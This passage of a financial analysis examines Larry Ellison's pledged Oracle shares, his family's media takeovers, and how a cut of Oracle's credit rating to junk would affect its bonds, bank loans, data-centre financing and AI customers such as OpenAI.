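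### Ellison's stake and the shares he has pledged

Ellison owned 1,158,375,174 Oracle shares on 21 September 2026, or 38.2% of the total. He had pledged 413 million of them as collateral for personal loans, up from 346 million a year earlier. These figures come from Oracle's latest proxy statement, as reported in *Larry Ellison Borrowed Against His Tesla and SpaceX Stock* (Ehsan, 2026). The pledged shares are about 36% of his stake and almost one in seven of all Oracle shares.

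Each Oracle share carries one vote, so Ellison doesn't have a majority. But if everyone voted, defeating him would take about four fifths of the shares he doesn't hold. He can also call a special meeting on his own, since that requires only 20% of the shares. Eight of the 13 directors nominated in 2025 were independent, which gives lenders some protection, though few boards overrule a founder with that many votes.

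Oracle bans every employee and director except Ellison from pledging its shares, according to the previous year's proxy statement (Oracle, 2025). A committee of independent directors reviews Ellison's loans every quarter, considering the main loan terms, the number and market value of the pledged shares, and his ability to repay without them. These factors do not include a limit on the number of shares he can pledge.

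The committee concluded in 2025 that the pledges posed no material risk to Oracle or its shareholders. It noted that they secured term loans, which have a fixed repayment date, rather than margin accounts, where a broker can demand more collateral at short notice. In the 2026 proxy, the board repeated its view that Ellison can repay the loans "without resorting to the pledged shares".

The value of the pledged shares fell even as their number rose. Oracle's share price dropped 53% in the year to 25 September 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Oracle gave Larry Ellison and his new co-CEOs nearly $1 billion*). On that basis, the 346 million shares were worth about $101 billion in September 2025, and the 413 million were worth $57 billion a year later.

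Ellison may have pledged the extra 67 million shares for new loans, or his banks may have wanted more collateral for existing ones. Those shares were worth $9.2 billion, about a sixth of what the original 346 million had lost in value. His banks therefore probably had a wide safety margin to begin with, unless he also repaid some debt or gave them other collateral.

He seems to have pledged other shares. In October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he had used Tesla and SpaceX stock as collateral, although the companies haven't confirmed this. Madata.GR's *Πώς χρηματοδοτήθηκε η εξαγορά της Warner Bros. Discovery* (2026) adds that he borrowed from five banks and pledged shares in Paramount Skydance, his son's company.

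The amount he owes is not publicly known. Oninvest, summarizing another *Journal* report, explains that the number of pledged shares may indicate how much he could borrow, not how much he has borrowed.

### What the fall in Oracle's share price cost him

Oracle's shares reached a record of about $345 in September 2025 and stood at about $124 on 16 July 2026, a week after S&P's downgrade. On his present holding, Ellison lost about $256 billion on paper, or 64%:

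*1.158 billion shares × ($345 − $124) ≈ $256 billion*

The shares then recovered somewhat before falling below $100 on 4 December. The table uses the September 2026 share counts for every date.

| Date | Share price | Whole stake, billions of dollars | Pledged shares, billions of dollars | Other shares, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record, September 2025 | $345 | 399.6 | 142.5 | 257.2 |
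| 16 July 2026 | $124 | 143.6 | 51.2 | 92.4 |
| 4 December 2026 | below $100 | below 115.8 | below 41.3 | below 74.5 |

By December, Ellison's stake had lost at least 71% of its peak value. He was still one of the richest people in the world, and his unpledged Oracle shares alone were worth tens of billions of dollars. But he had much less to borrow against than when his family began bidding for Warner Bros. Discovery.

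### Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery

Skydance, the film company founded by Ellison's son David, took over Paramount in August 2025 in a deal worth about $8 billion. The family contributed about $6 billion, according to press reports. RedBird Capital, an investment firm, supplied most of the rest.

Four months later Paramount made a hostile bid of $30 a share, or $108 billion including debt, for Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of HBO and CNN. Warner's board preferred to sell its studio and streaming business to Netflix for about $83 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that the board called Paramount's funding "illusory" because it depended on a family trust that the Ellisons could change or revoke before the deal closed.

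On 22 December Larry Ellison irrevocably and personally guaranteed $40.4 billion of the equity, the part of the price that investors rather than lenders would provide. His guarantee also covered any damages claims against Paramount. According to TheWrap's *Larry Ellison Makes ‘Irrevocable Personal Guarantee’ of $40.4 Billion*, he promised not to revoke the trust or "adversely transfer" its assets while a deal was pending.

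Paramount beat Netflix in the contest for Warner Bros. Discovery, raised its price to about $31 a share and completed the purchase on 6 October 2026. *Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery's $110 Billion Merger Closes* (Manfredi, 2026) describes a legal fight with 12 state attorneys general before the deal closed. The combined company is now called Skydance.

| | Skydance's takeover of Paramount | Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery |
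|---|---|---|
| Price | About $8 billion | $81 billion for the shares, or $110 billion including debt |
| Paid by the Ellison family | About $6 billion | About $17 billion of $47 billion in new equity |
| Larry Ellison's personal guarantee | None reported | $40.4 billion |
| Status in December 2026 | Completed in August 2025 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

The $17 billion is a Bloomberg estimate that Ehsan cites. It is more than the $11.8 billion the family offered in an early version of the bid, when three Gulf sovereign wealth funds were to provide $24 billion. But it is well under half of what Ellison had guaranteed. Once investors had paid for the new shares, the equity guarantee presumably had nothing left to cover.

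Completing the deal also removed the risk that the family trust would have to reimburse Paramount for a failed purchase. In July, BigGo Finance's *Larry Ellison Could Face Nearly $10 Billion Hit* (2026) reported that the reimbursement could be up to $9.8 billion, made up of a $7 billion termination fee and $2.8 billion that Paramount had already paid to Netflix.

Skydance sold the new shares at $12 each, and by 21 October they had fallen 41%, which would make the family's $17 billion investment worth about $10 billion. But even the roughly $23 billion the Ellisons spent on the two takeovers together was about one-eleventh of the value Larry Ellison's Oracle stake lost between September 2025 and July 2026.

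### What the deals have to do with Oracle

The equity for the family's media deals came from the family and other investors, and the pledged Oracle shares belong to Ellison. The documents don't support the impression given by some coverage that Oracle is paying for the family's media companies. Oracle pays Ellison a salary, bonuses and the same dividend per share as other shareholders, and he can spend that money as he likes.

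The family's ability to pay depends heavily on Oracle's share price. Fortune (2025) reported that Paramount's filing cited the trust's 1.16 billion Oracle shares, then worth about $252 billion, as proof that it could meet its commitments. Days later, the shares fell 11% in one session and Ellison's fortune shrank by $24.9 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Drop Pressures Ellison After Warner Bros. Backstop Pledge* (2025).

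The share price also determines how many shares Ellison would have to sell. To keep $17 billion after federal capital gains tax of 23.8%, a founder whose shares cost almost nothing has to sell about $22.3 billion of stock. Ellison could have done that with 65 million shares at the September 2025 peak, but at $100 he would need 223 million, or 19% of his stake. Selling would also reduce his votes, which helps explain why he normally borrows instead. Dobler (2026), in *Ellison verschuldet sich für Warner, statt Oracle-Aktien zu verkaufen*, notes that he borrowed again for Warner.

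There is much less evidence that the deals affect Oracle's credit. S&P's conditions for a cut to junk do not concern Ellison's finances, and neither do the reasons Moody's gave in November for its negative outlook.

Ellison's debts and Oracle's are also legally separate. Oracle is a corporation, so its shareholders can lose what they invested but don't owe its debts. If Oracle defaulted, its bondholders couldn't claim Ellison's Tesla shares or his share of Skydance. Likewise, Ellison's banks can claim only what belongs to him. If they seized all 413 million pledged shares, Oracle would have different shareholders but the same cash, contracts and debts.

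Any effect on Oracle's credit would therefore be indirect. Sales of Ellison's shares could make it harder for Oracle to raise equity, or his need for money could change how he wants Oracle to use its cash.

### Could his banks force him to sell?

A bank that lends against shares usually limits the loan to a fraction of their value. If the price falls too far, the borrower has to repay some of the loan or provide more collateral, and if he can't, the bank sells the shares. A term loan can include such a limit even though it isn't a margin account.

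Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ellison owes $20 billion against his 413 million pledged shares and the loan may not exceed half their value. At September's price of $137, the loan would have been 35% of the collateral's value. At $100 it would be 48%. At $80 the shares would be worth $33 billion, and he would have to pledge another 87 million shares or sell 87 million and use the proceeds to repay $7 billion.

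Ellison has 745 million other Oracle shares, so in this example he could keep adding collateral until the price fell to about $35. Even if he had borrowed the maximum in September, about $28 billion, he wouldn't run out of Oracle shares to pledge until the price fell to about $49. So he probably wouldn't have to sell unless Oracle's shares halved again or his loans are much larger or stricter than in the example.

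Fortune (2024) described several executives whose lenders had forced such sales, among them Charif Souki, co-founder of the gas company Tellurian. Ellison's Tesla and SpaceX holdings are another source of collateral, but a slump in AI could hurt all three companies at once.

A forced sale would hurt Oracle mainly by lowering its share price. The 87 million shares in the example are about as many as Oracle sold in its November offering, but Oracle would get none of the money from the forced sale. At $80 a share, it would have to issue 125 million shares to raise $10 billion, compared with 86 million in November.

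In September, Ellison called off a planned sale of as many as 50 million shares, then valued at roughly $7.5 billion, before selling any, according to Business Standard's *Larry Ellison cancels plan to sell Oracle stock* (2026). That suggested he wasn't under pressure, but the shares have since fallen by more than a quarter, so it is less reassuring now. American rules generally require him to report a sale within two business days, so Oracle's lenders would soon know if he started selling.

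### Would he resist selling new shares?

New shares reduce Ellison's percentage of the company unless he buys some of them, which gives him a reason to prefer debt.

Larry Ellison's stake in Oracle fell from 40.2% of its 2.88 billion shares on 12 June (Oracle, 2026) to 38.2% after the summer share sale. If he bought none of the November shares, he now has about 37.1%. To stay at 40.2%, he would have had to buy about $12 billion of the roughly $30 billion of common stock that Oracle sold. If Oracle sold another $20 billion at $100 a share, he would still have about 35%, so he could allow a good deal more dilution without losing much control.

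Oracle's timing is harder to defend. It relied on borrowing for most of fiscal 2026, when its shares were much more expensive, and sold common stock only after the price had collapsed. At the late September 2025 price of about $291, it could have raised the same $30 billion with 103 million shares instead of roughly 227 million. Ellison may have resisted dilution until the rating was in danger, or Oracle's managers, like S&P, may not have expected to need so much money. The share sales are consistent with both explanations.

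### Dividends and buybacks

Ellison's finances would most plausibly influence Oracle's through the dividend. At $2 a share, it pays him about $2.3 billion a year before tax. If he owed $20 billion at 6% interest, that would cover his $1.2 billion annual interest bill almost twice. If Oracle cut the dividend, he would have to find the lost income elsewhere, perhaps by borrowing more.

Oracle pays its shareholders about $6.2 billion a year in dividends at the current share count. Its free cash flow is negative, so it is in effect raising outside money to pay them. Stopping the dividends would save about 15% of the cash deficit that S&P forecast for fiscal 2027. Lenders would welcome that, but Oracle has kept paying. Ellison's loans aren't necessarily the reason, because large companies rarely cut their dividends if they can avoid it.

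Share buybacks used to be a bigger concern. Oracle spent about $37 billion on them in fiscal 2021 and 2022, and because Ellison kept his shares, each buyback increased his percentage of the company at no cost to him. Oracle cut its buybacks to less than $2 billion a year over the next three years. Since June it has been selling enough shares to reverse part of the earlier increase in his stake.

### Why he wants to keep the rating

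Ellison has a strong financial reason to accept share sales that protect the rating. In November Oracle sold new shares for $14.67 less than the previous closing price, a total discount of about $1.3 billion, of which he bore roughly $0.5 billion. If a cut to junk took even 5% off a share price of $100, he would lose $5.8 billion. The same fall would reduce the value of the collateral for his loans, which adds to his incentive.

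The November sale also shows that Oracle was willing to accept a short-term loss to Larry Ellison. Oracle's shares fell 8.8% on the day of the sale, which cut the value of his stake by about $13 billion, and he had good reason to fear such a fall beforehand.

Larry Ellison's interests differ from lenders' when protecting the rating would mean turning down AI contracts, because more than a third of any gain from those contracts would be his. His stock options also reward growth, but they are worth very little compared with his shares. Their exercise price is $280, so Oracle's share price would have to nearly triple before he could profit from exercising them.

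## What a fall to junk would change

If Oracle were cut to junk, some investors would have to sell its bonds, new borrowing would cost more, and developers would find it harder to raise money against Oracle's promise to pay rent. Oracle wouldn't have to repay its existing bonds early, and the interest on nearly all of them would stay the same. A cut by S&P alone would do much less damage than cuts by two agencies, because Oracle's bonds would stay in the main investment-grade indices.

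### Two agencies would have to move

A bond index is a list of bonds that meet certain rules, and many funds promise to hold roughly what is on the list. JRJ reported that Oracle's November prospectus gave expected ratings of Baa2 from Moody's, BBB- from S&P and BBB from Fitch. An index provider must turn those three ratings into one to decide whether the bonds count as investment grade.

Bloomberg uses the middle of the three ratings. ICE, which runs the main competing set of indices, uses their average, rounded to the nearest notch. To calculate the average, each notch is given a number, with BBB as 9, BBB- as 10 and BB+ as 11. If S&P cut Oracle to BB+ and the other two agencies kept their ratings at the equivalent of BBB, the average would be (11 + 9 + 9) ÷ 3, or 9.7, which rounds to BBB-.

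| S&P | Moody's | Fitch | Bloomberg's middle rating | ICE's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBB- (now) | Baa2 | BBB | BBB | BBB |
| BB+ | Baa2 | BBB | BBB | BBB- |
| BB+ | Baa3 | BBB | BBB- | BBB- |
| BB+ | Ba1 | BBB | BB+, junk | BBB- |
| BB+ | Ba1 | BBB- | BB+, junk | BB+, junk |
| BB | Baa3 | BBB- | BBB- | BB+, junk |

Oracle would leave Bloomberg's investment-grade index only if two agencies rated it junk. Moody's and Fitch both rate it two notches above junk, so one of them would have to cut by two notches, in addition to S&P cutting by another notch. ICE's rule can classify Oracle differently. In the fourth row, Oracle is junk for Bloomberg and investment grade for ICE, and in the last row the reverse is true.

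Moody's cut Ford to junk in September 2019, but the carmaker's bonds stayed in Bloomberg's investment-grade index for another six months, until S&P also cut Ford to junk.

Some investors follow stricter rules. The European Central Bank's *Understanding what happens when "angels fall"* (2020) reports that some index providers use the lowest of the three ratings. A pension fund can also write such a rule into its instructions to a manager, who might then have to sell if S&P alone cut Oracle to junk. Nobody publishes how much of Oracle's debt such investors hold.

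### How large Oracle would be in the junk market

A fall to junk would add Oracle's $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index to a US junk-bond market worth roughly $1.5 trillion. Oracle would then make up about 7% of that market. Oracle's total has probably grown since July, because the company sold another $10 billion of notes in November.

Fallen angels usually have much less debt than Oracle. About $42 billion of US corporate bonds fell to junk in the first ten months of 2025, and only $6 billion in all of 2024, according to Barclays figures in Bloomberg Law's *More Bonds Are Being Cut to Junk* (2025). A fall by Oracle alone would add almost three times the 2025 figure.

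The best-known recent cases are Ford and the food company Kraft Heinz, which both left Bloomberg's investment-grade index in early 2020.

| | Kraft Heinz | Ford |
|---|---|---|
| Second agency cut it to junk | February 2020 | March 2020 |
| Bonds affected | More than $20 billion | About $36 billion |
| First bond sale afterwards | May 2020, $3.5 billion at 3.875% to 5.5% | April 2020, $8 billion at 8.5% to 9.625% |
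| Back to investment grade at two agencies | 2022 | Autumn 2023 |

Both companies were able to borrow within three months of their downgrades, and both recovered within four years. Ford paid much more to borrow, partly because the pandemic had closed its factories. But it also had help that Oracle couldn't count on. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said it would buy bonds of companies that had recently fallen to junk, and the market recovered quickly.

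Junk-bond funds would not necessarily buy all the Oracle bonds that investment-grade funds sold, because many of them follow versions of the index that limit each borrower to 2% of the total. If every investor in the junk-bond market, enlarged by Oracle's debt, held Oracle at that limit, they would own about $32 billion of its bonds, or little more than a quarter. The rest would have to stay with investment-grade investors who were free to keep them, or go to buyers who chose to hold more Oracle debt than its share of the index.

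That $32 billion might be enough. If the holders of a quarter of Oracle's bonds had to sell (a share invented for illustration), they would be selling about $29 billion, slightly less than the $32 billion. If the holders of half the bonds had to sell, they would be selling $59 billion, and the price would have to fall far enough to attract bargain hunters.

### What happened to earlier fallen angels

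Most of the damage from a cut to junk usually comes before the cut. The ECB tracked the price of credit default swaps, which insure against default, around two dates: the day a first agency cut a company to junk and the day the company lost its last investment-grade rating. Prices generally rose well before the first date and changed little just after it. They fell part of the way back after the second, which suggests that sellers had pushed the bonds below what they were worth.

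Oracle's experience since July fits the first part of that pattern, because the cost of insuring its debt has nearly doubled without another downgrade. This doesn't prove a downgrade will follow. The ECB looked only at companies that fell to junk, so its results leave out companies whose debt became more expensive to insure in the same way but that kept their investment-grade ratings.

The ECB also found evidence of forced selling. Funds reduced their holdings of a bond around the time it fell to junk, but not after other downgrades. Other downgrades also signal higher risk, so the sales probably had more to do with the funds' rules.

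Funds have some freedom in how they follow those rules. Among bond funds that track an index, 93% hold only some of its bonds, and they can often keep a bond for a while after it leaves the index, which spreads the selling over time. The ECB compared the spreads on downgraded bonds with the price of insuring the same debt to see whether the bonds had become hard to trade. It found no general sign that they had, but did find some during the pandemic, when many companies fell to junk at once.

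In 20 years of Moody's data cited by the ECB, nearly a quarter of fallen angels returned to investment grade, almost half stayed in junk and 12% defaulted. The remaining sixth or so presumably stopped being rated, perhaps because another company bought them or they repaid their bonds.

Kraft Heinz sold businesses to pay down debt, and Ford suspended its dividend. Oracle could take similar steps, but its return to investment grade would depend mostly on what its data centres earned.

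Companies also tend to sell fewer bonds after falling to junk, and they often borrow early if they expect the downgrade. Oracle's decision to raise the full amount of its four-year allowance within a week in November looks like such a precaution, though Oracle had said it needed the money this fiscal year anyway.

### Which contracts depend on the rating

Oracle warned in its annual report that a downgrade could raise the interest on "certain outstanding or future debt". The word "outstanding" mostly concerns its bank loans. Oracle describes interest margins that vary with its rating for two bank agreements, but describes no such term for its bonds, so their fixed rates would apparently stay the same. (Some companies do promise bondholders a "step-up", a higher rate after a downgrade.)

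| Arrangement | Amount | What a cut to junk would do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate bonds | About $122 billion in May | Lower their market price, but apparently not change Oracle's interest |
| Revolving credit, which Oracle can borrow and repay as it likes until 2031 | $10 billion, none of it borrowed in May | Raise the margin, to no more than 1.5 percentage points |
| Term loan | $5.1 billion | Raise the margin from 1.35 points to no more than 1.625 |
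| Commercial paper | $1.5 billion of a possible $10 billion | Close most of the market to Oracle |
| New data-centre leases | Unknown | Raise the rent, or make landlords unwilling to sign |
| Certain other contracts | Unknown | Require collateral or a bank's guarantee |

Higher interest on its bank loans would be a minor cost for Oracle. If it borrowed the full $10 billion of revolving credit and the interest margin rose from the bottom of its range to the top, Oracle would pay $62.5 million more a year. The term loan would cost at most $14 million more.

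A fall to junk could shut Oracle out of the commercial paper market altogether. Buyers of these short-term loans want very safe borrowers, and some were already put off when S&P cut Oracle's short-term rating to A-3 in July. Oracle could replace its $1.5 billion of commercial paper with its revolving credit at a slightly higher rate, but that would leave it less credit for an emergency.

A demand for collateral could be more awkward because it might come at once. A supplier worried about a customer can ask for a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the customer doesn't. Oracle doesn't disclose how many of its contracts allow this or how much money they involve. One group likely to allow it is Oracle's $13.3 billion of purchase obligations, mostly for electricity. Oracle could provide security for that full amount from the cash it held after its November fundraising, but it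 would have less to spend on chips.

Oracle also warned that a downgrade could make it ineligible to contract with certain customers, which it doesn't name. A company planning to run its payroll on Oracle's software for ten years might well require a supplier with an investment-grade rating, and losing such customers would hurt the steadiest part of Oracle's business.

None of the terms Oracle describes makes a downgrade a default. The revolving credit agreement does require EBITDA to be at least three times net interest expense (interest paid minus interest earned) at the end of every quarter. On Oracle's reported figures for fiscal 2026, EBITDA was 7.8 times net interest expense, though the ratio under the agreement may differ because the agreement defines both terms in its own way.

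A cut to junk would bring Oracle closer to that limit only by raising its interest bill. If EBITDA stayed at $29.9 billion, net interest would have to rise from $3.8 billion to about $10 billion to breach the limit. At an interest rate of 8.8%, that would take about $70 billion of additional debt. Oracle is much more likely to breach the limit through a collapse in earnings. If it did, the banks could cancel the credit line and demand repayment of any money it had drawn.

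### How much more interest Oracle would pay

Apart from the bank loans, a downgrade would raise Oracle's interest rate only on new borrowing and on debt that it replaces:

*extra yearly interest = (refinanced debt + new debt) × rise in the interest rate*

According to its annual report, Oracle has $22.9 billion of debt falling due between fiscal 2028 and fiscal 2030. If it refinanced all of that and borrowed $20 billion more, which would break the limit it set in October, it would borrow $42.9 billion in total. The average rate on its November notes was 7.8%. If a cut to junk added one percentage point, Oracle would pay 8.8% on that borrowing.

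| Extra yearly interest by fiscal 2030, billions of dollars | Cut adds 1 point | Cut adds 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| On $22.9 billion of refinanced debt | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| On $20 billion of new debt | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Total as a share of fiscal 2026 EBITDA | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Oracle could afford either amount. It already faces a larger increase even if it isn't downgraded again, because replacing $22.9 billion of debt that costs about 4%, Oracle's average rate, with debt at 7.8% would add $0.87 billion a year in interest.

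Losing the ability to borrow would be much more serious than paying an extra percentage point of interest, but Oracle has some protection against it. Of the $10.1 billion due next fiscal year (2028), about $4.5 billion is the final payment on the term loan, which Oracle can postpone by up to two years without asking the banks. That would leave about $5.6 billion to refinance that year. But if the cash deficits are as large as S&P forecast in July, Oracle will also need new money by then, and investors would have to decide whether to lend to a junk-rated company that was still spending more than it earned.

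Lenders to junk-rated companies often ask for collateral, and Oracle's existing bonds are unsecured. If Oracle pledged its chips or buildings to new lenders, those lenders would have a claim on these assets ahead of existing bondholders in a bankruptcy, unless the terms of the existing bonds prevented it.

### Developers borrow on Oracle's credit

Oracle's landlords depend on its rating even more directly than Oracle does. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), by Clifford Chance, the law firm that advised on Oracle's Michigan campus, explains that a data-centre bond can't normally be rated higher than the tenant and its guarantor justify. A developer can improve the bond's rating by negotiating a stricter lease, but only up to that ceiling. If Oracle fell to junk, the developer of a new building with Oracle as its only tenant would probably have to raise junk debt.

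The Michigan campus shows what would happen to a project that is already financed. Ranganathan describes its $14 billion of debt as explicitly linked to Oracle's rating. KBRA (2026), a smaller American rating agency, rated the notes BBB in May and said it could lower that rating if the credit of the tenant, Oracle, weakened. By July, S&P rated Oracle itself one notch lower than KBRA had rated the notes.

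A cut to junk would first hurt the investors who hold the notes financing the Michigan data center. *Oracle Lands Financing for Michigan Data Center Project* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that the notes pay 7.5% and fall due in 2045, and that the investment firm Pimco bought $10 billion of them. None of the published descriptions of the notes mentions a rate increase after a downgrade. If the rate did not rise, the landlord's payments would stay the same and construction could continue, but the notes would be worth less to Pimco and the other investors.

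The rent would stay the same too. KBRA reports that under the Michigan leases, rent starts on a fixed date and Oracle can't cancel if delivery is late. As with the New Mexico lease, Oracle could in theory owe rent on an unfinished building, but KBRA sees a substantial cushion between expected completion and the lease dates.

Projects that have a lease but no long-term funding are in a much weaker position. Their developers would have to turn to the junk market, where data-centre companies had already raised $37 billion by late October, more than four times the 2025 total. MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here’s Why* (2026), a repost of a *Forbes* article, reports that yields had reached double digits. Borrowing for one more campus the size of the Michigan project would equal almost two fifths of what the market had lent to data centres in those ten months.

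A developer that borrows $14 billion and repays it in equal yearly instalments over 17 years would pay about $1.48 billion a year at 7.5% interest. At 10%, it would pay $1.75 billion, or 18% more, and would need at least enough extra rent to cover the difference.

If Oracle had to pay the difference, its rent for a campus of about one gigawatt would rise by roughly $0.26 billion a year. The earlier estimates suggest that Oracle keeps between $1.2 billion and $4.1 billion a year per gigawatt before paying staff and interest. It could easily absorb the higher rent at the top of that range but would struggle to at the bottom. If the lease had already fixed the rent, the developer would have to accept a lower profit or give up the project.

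A stronger company could rescue some of these projects by guaranteeing the tenant's rent. Clifford Chance describes deals in which a large technology company does this for an unrated tenant, and the resulting bonds qualify as investment grade. OpenAI could ask Microsoft or Amazon for such a guarantee. Either company would presumably want something in return, and might prefer to take the building itself.

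### OpenAI and other builders of data centres

A cut to junk would probably delay OpenAI's computing power more than reduce it. Oracle has already financed some of the capacity, and OpenAI could buy more from Amazon and others. But finished data centres are scarce, and as of September, Oracle had not yet delivered most of the 4.5 gigawatts. If developers had to spend six months looking for lenders, OpenAI's computers would arrive that much later.

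The delay in opening would also raise Oracle's leverage, which could lead to another downgrade and make the next developer's loan harder to arrange. Oracle could stop this cycle by halting equipment orders, but it would then grow more slowly than its lenders expect.

A fall to junk would affect other AI companies unevenly. Investment-grade funds that sold Oracle's bonds would have to reinvest the money, much of it in bonds from companies like Microsoft and Amazon, which could slightly lower those companies' borrowing costs. Junk-bond investors would have to make room in their portfolios for Oracle's bonds, perhaps by selling those of smaller computing companies such as CoreWeave. Those smaller companies would then have to offer higher yields to borrow.

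Investors might also take Oracle's problems as a sign of trouble elsewhere. Peck (2026) argues in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* that Oracle's difficulties matter so much because AI investment has been driving much of US economic growth. Construction firms and equipment suppliers would also lose business if lenders stopped funding weaker data-centre companies.

Losses could also spread along a chain of payments: OpenAI's investors fund OpenAI, which pays Oracle, which pays its landlords, who repay their lenders. A lender to a building in Michigan can therefore lose money if investors become less willing to buy OpenAI's shares.

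### Would the market take it calmly?

A fall to junk might be orderly because investors have had plenty of time to prepare. Oracle's bonds already pay junk-like yields, so anyone who bought them in November was paid for much of the risk of a downgrade to junk. Managers who know they will have to sell after a downgrade can start selling now, and others can set aside money to buy. The ECB's finding that prices moved little after the first cut to junk supports this view.

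But even if the price is already low and investors expect a loss, a fund whose rules force it to sell would still have to sell, and a supplier with the right to ask for collateral could still ask for it. Oracle would still have to obtain any bank guarantee it needed, and developers would still have to find loans.

For the bonds themselves, the first argument is stronger. A cut by S&P alone would leave Oracle in both major families of indices, giving investors still more warning before a second agency acted. Once Bloomberg removed the bonds, many funds could sell gradually. The main reason for doubt is Oracle's size. Earlier fallen angels were much smaller, so their experience may not be a reliable guide.

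The objection is more convincing for contracts and new data centres. Their terms are mostly private, so investors can't have priced them accurately. And when a developer can't get a loan, no one steps in the way bargain hunters do when prices fall far enough. The resulting delay in construction could cost Oracle more than the extra interest on its own debt.

The cause of the downgrade would also matter. If Oracle narrowly missed its leverage target because two buildings opened late, other borrowers would be healthy and buyers would have money to spend. If the agencies cut Oracle because OpenAI couldn't pay, investors would probably be trying to sell CoreWeave, SpaceX and many data-centre bonds at the same time. The ECB cautioned that its reassuring averages might not apply when many companies fall to junk at once.
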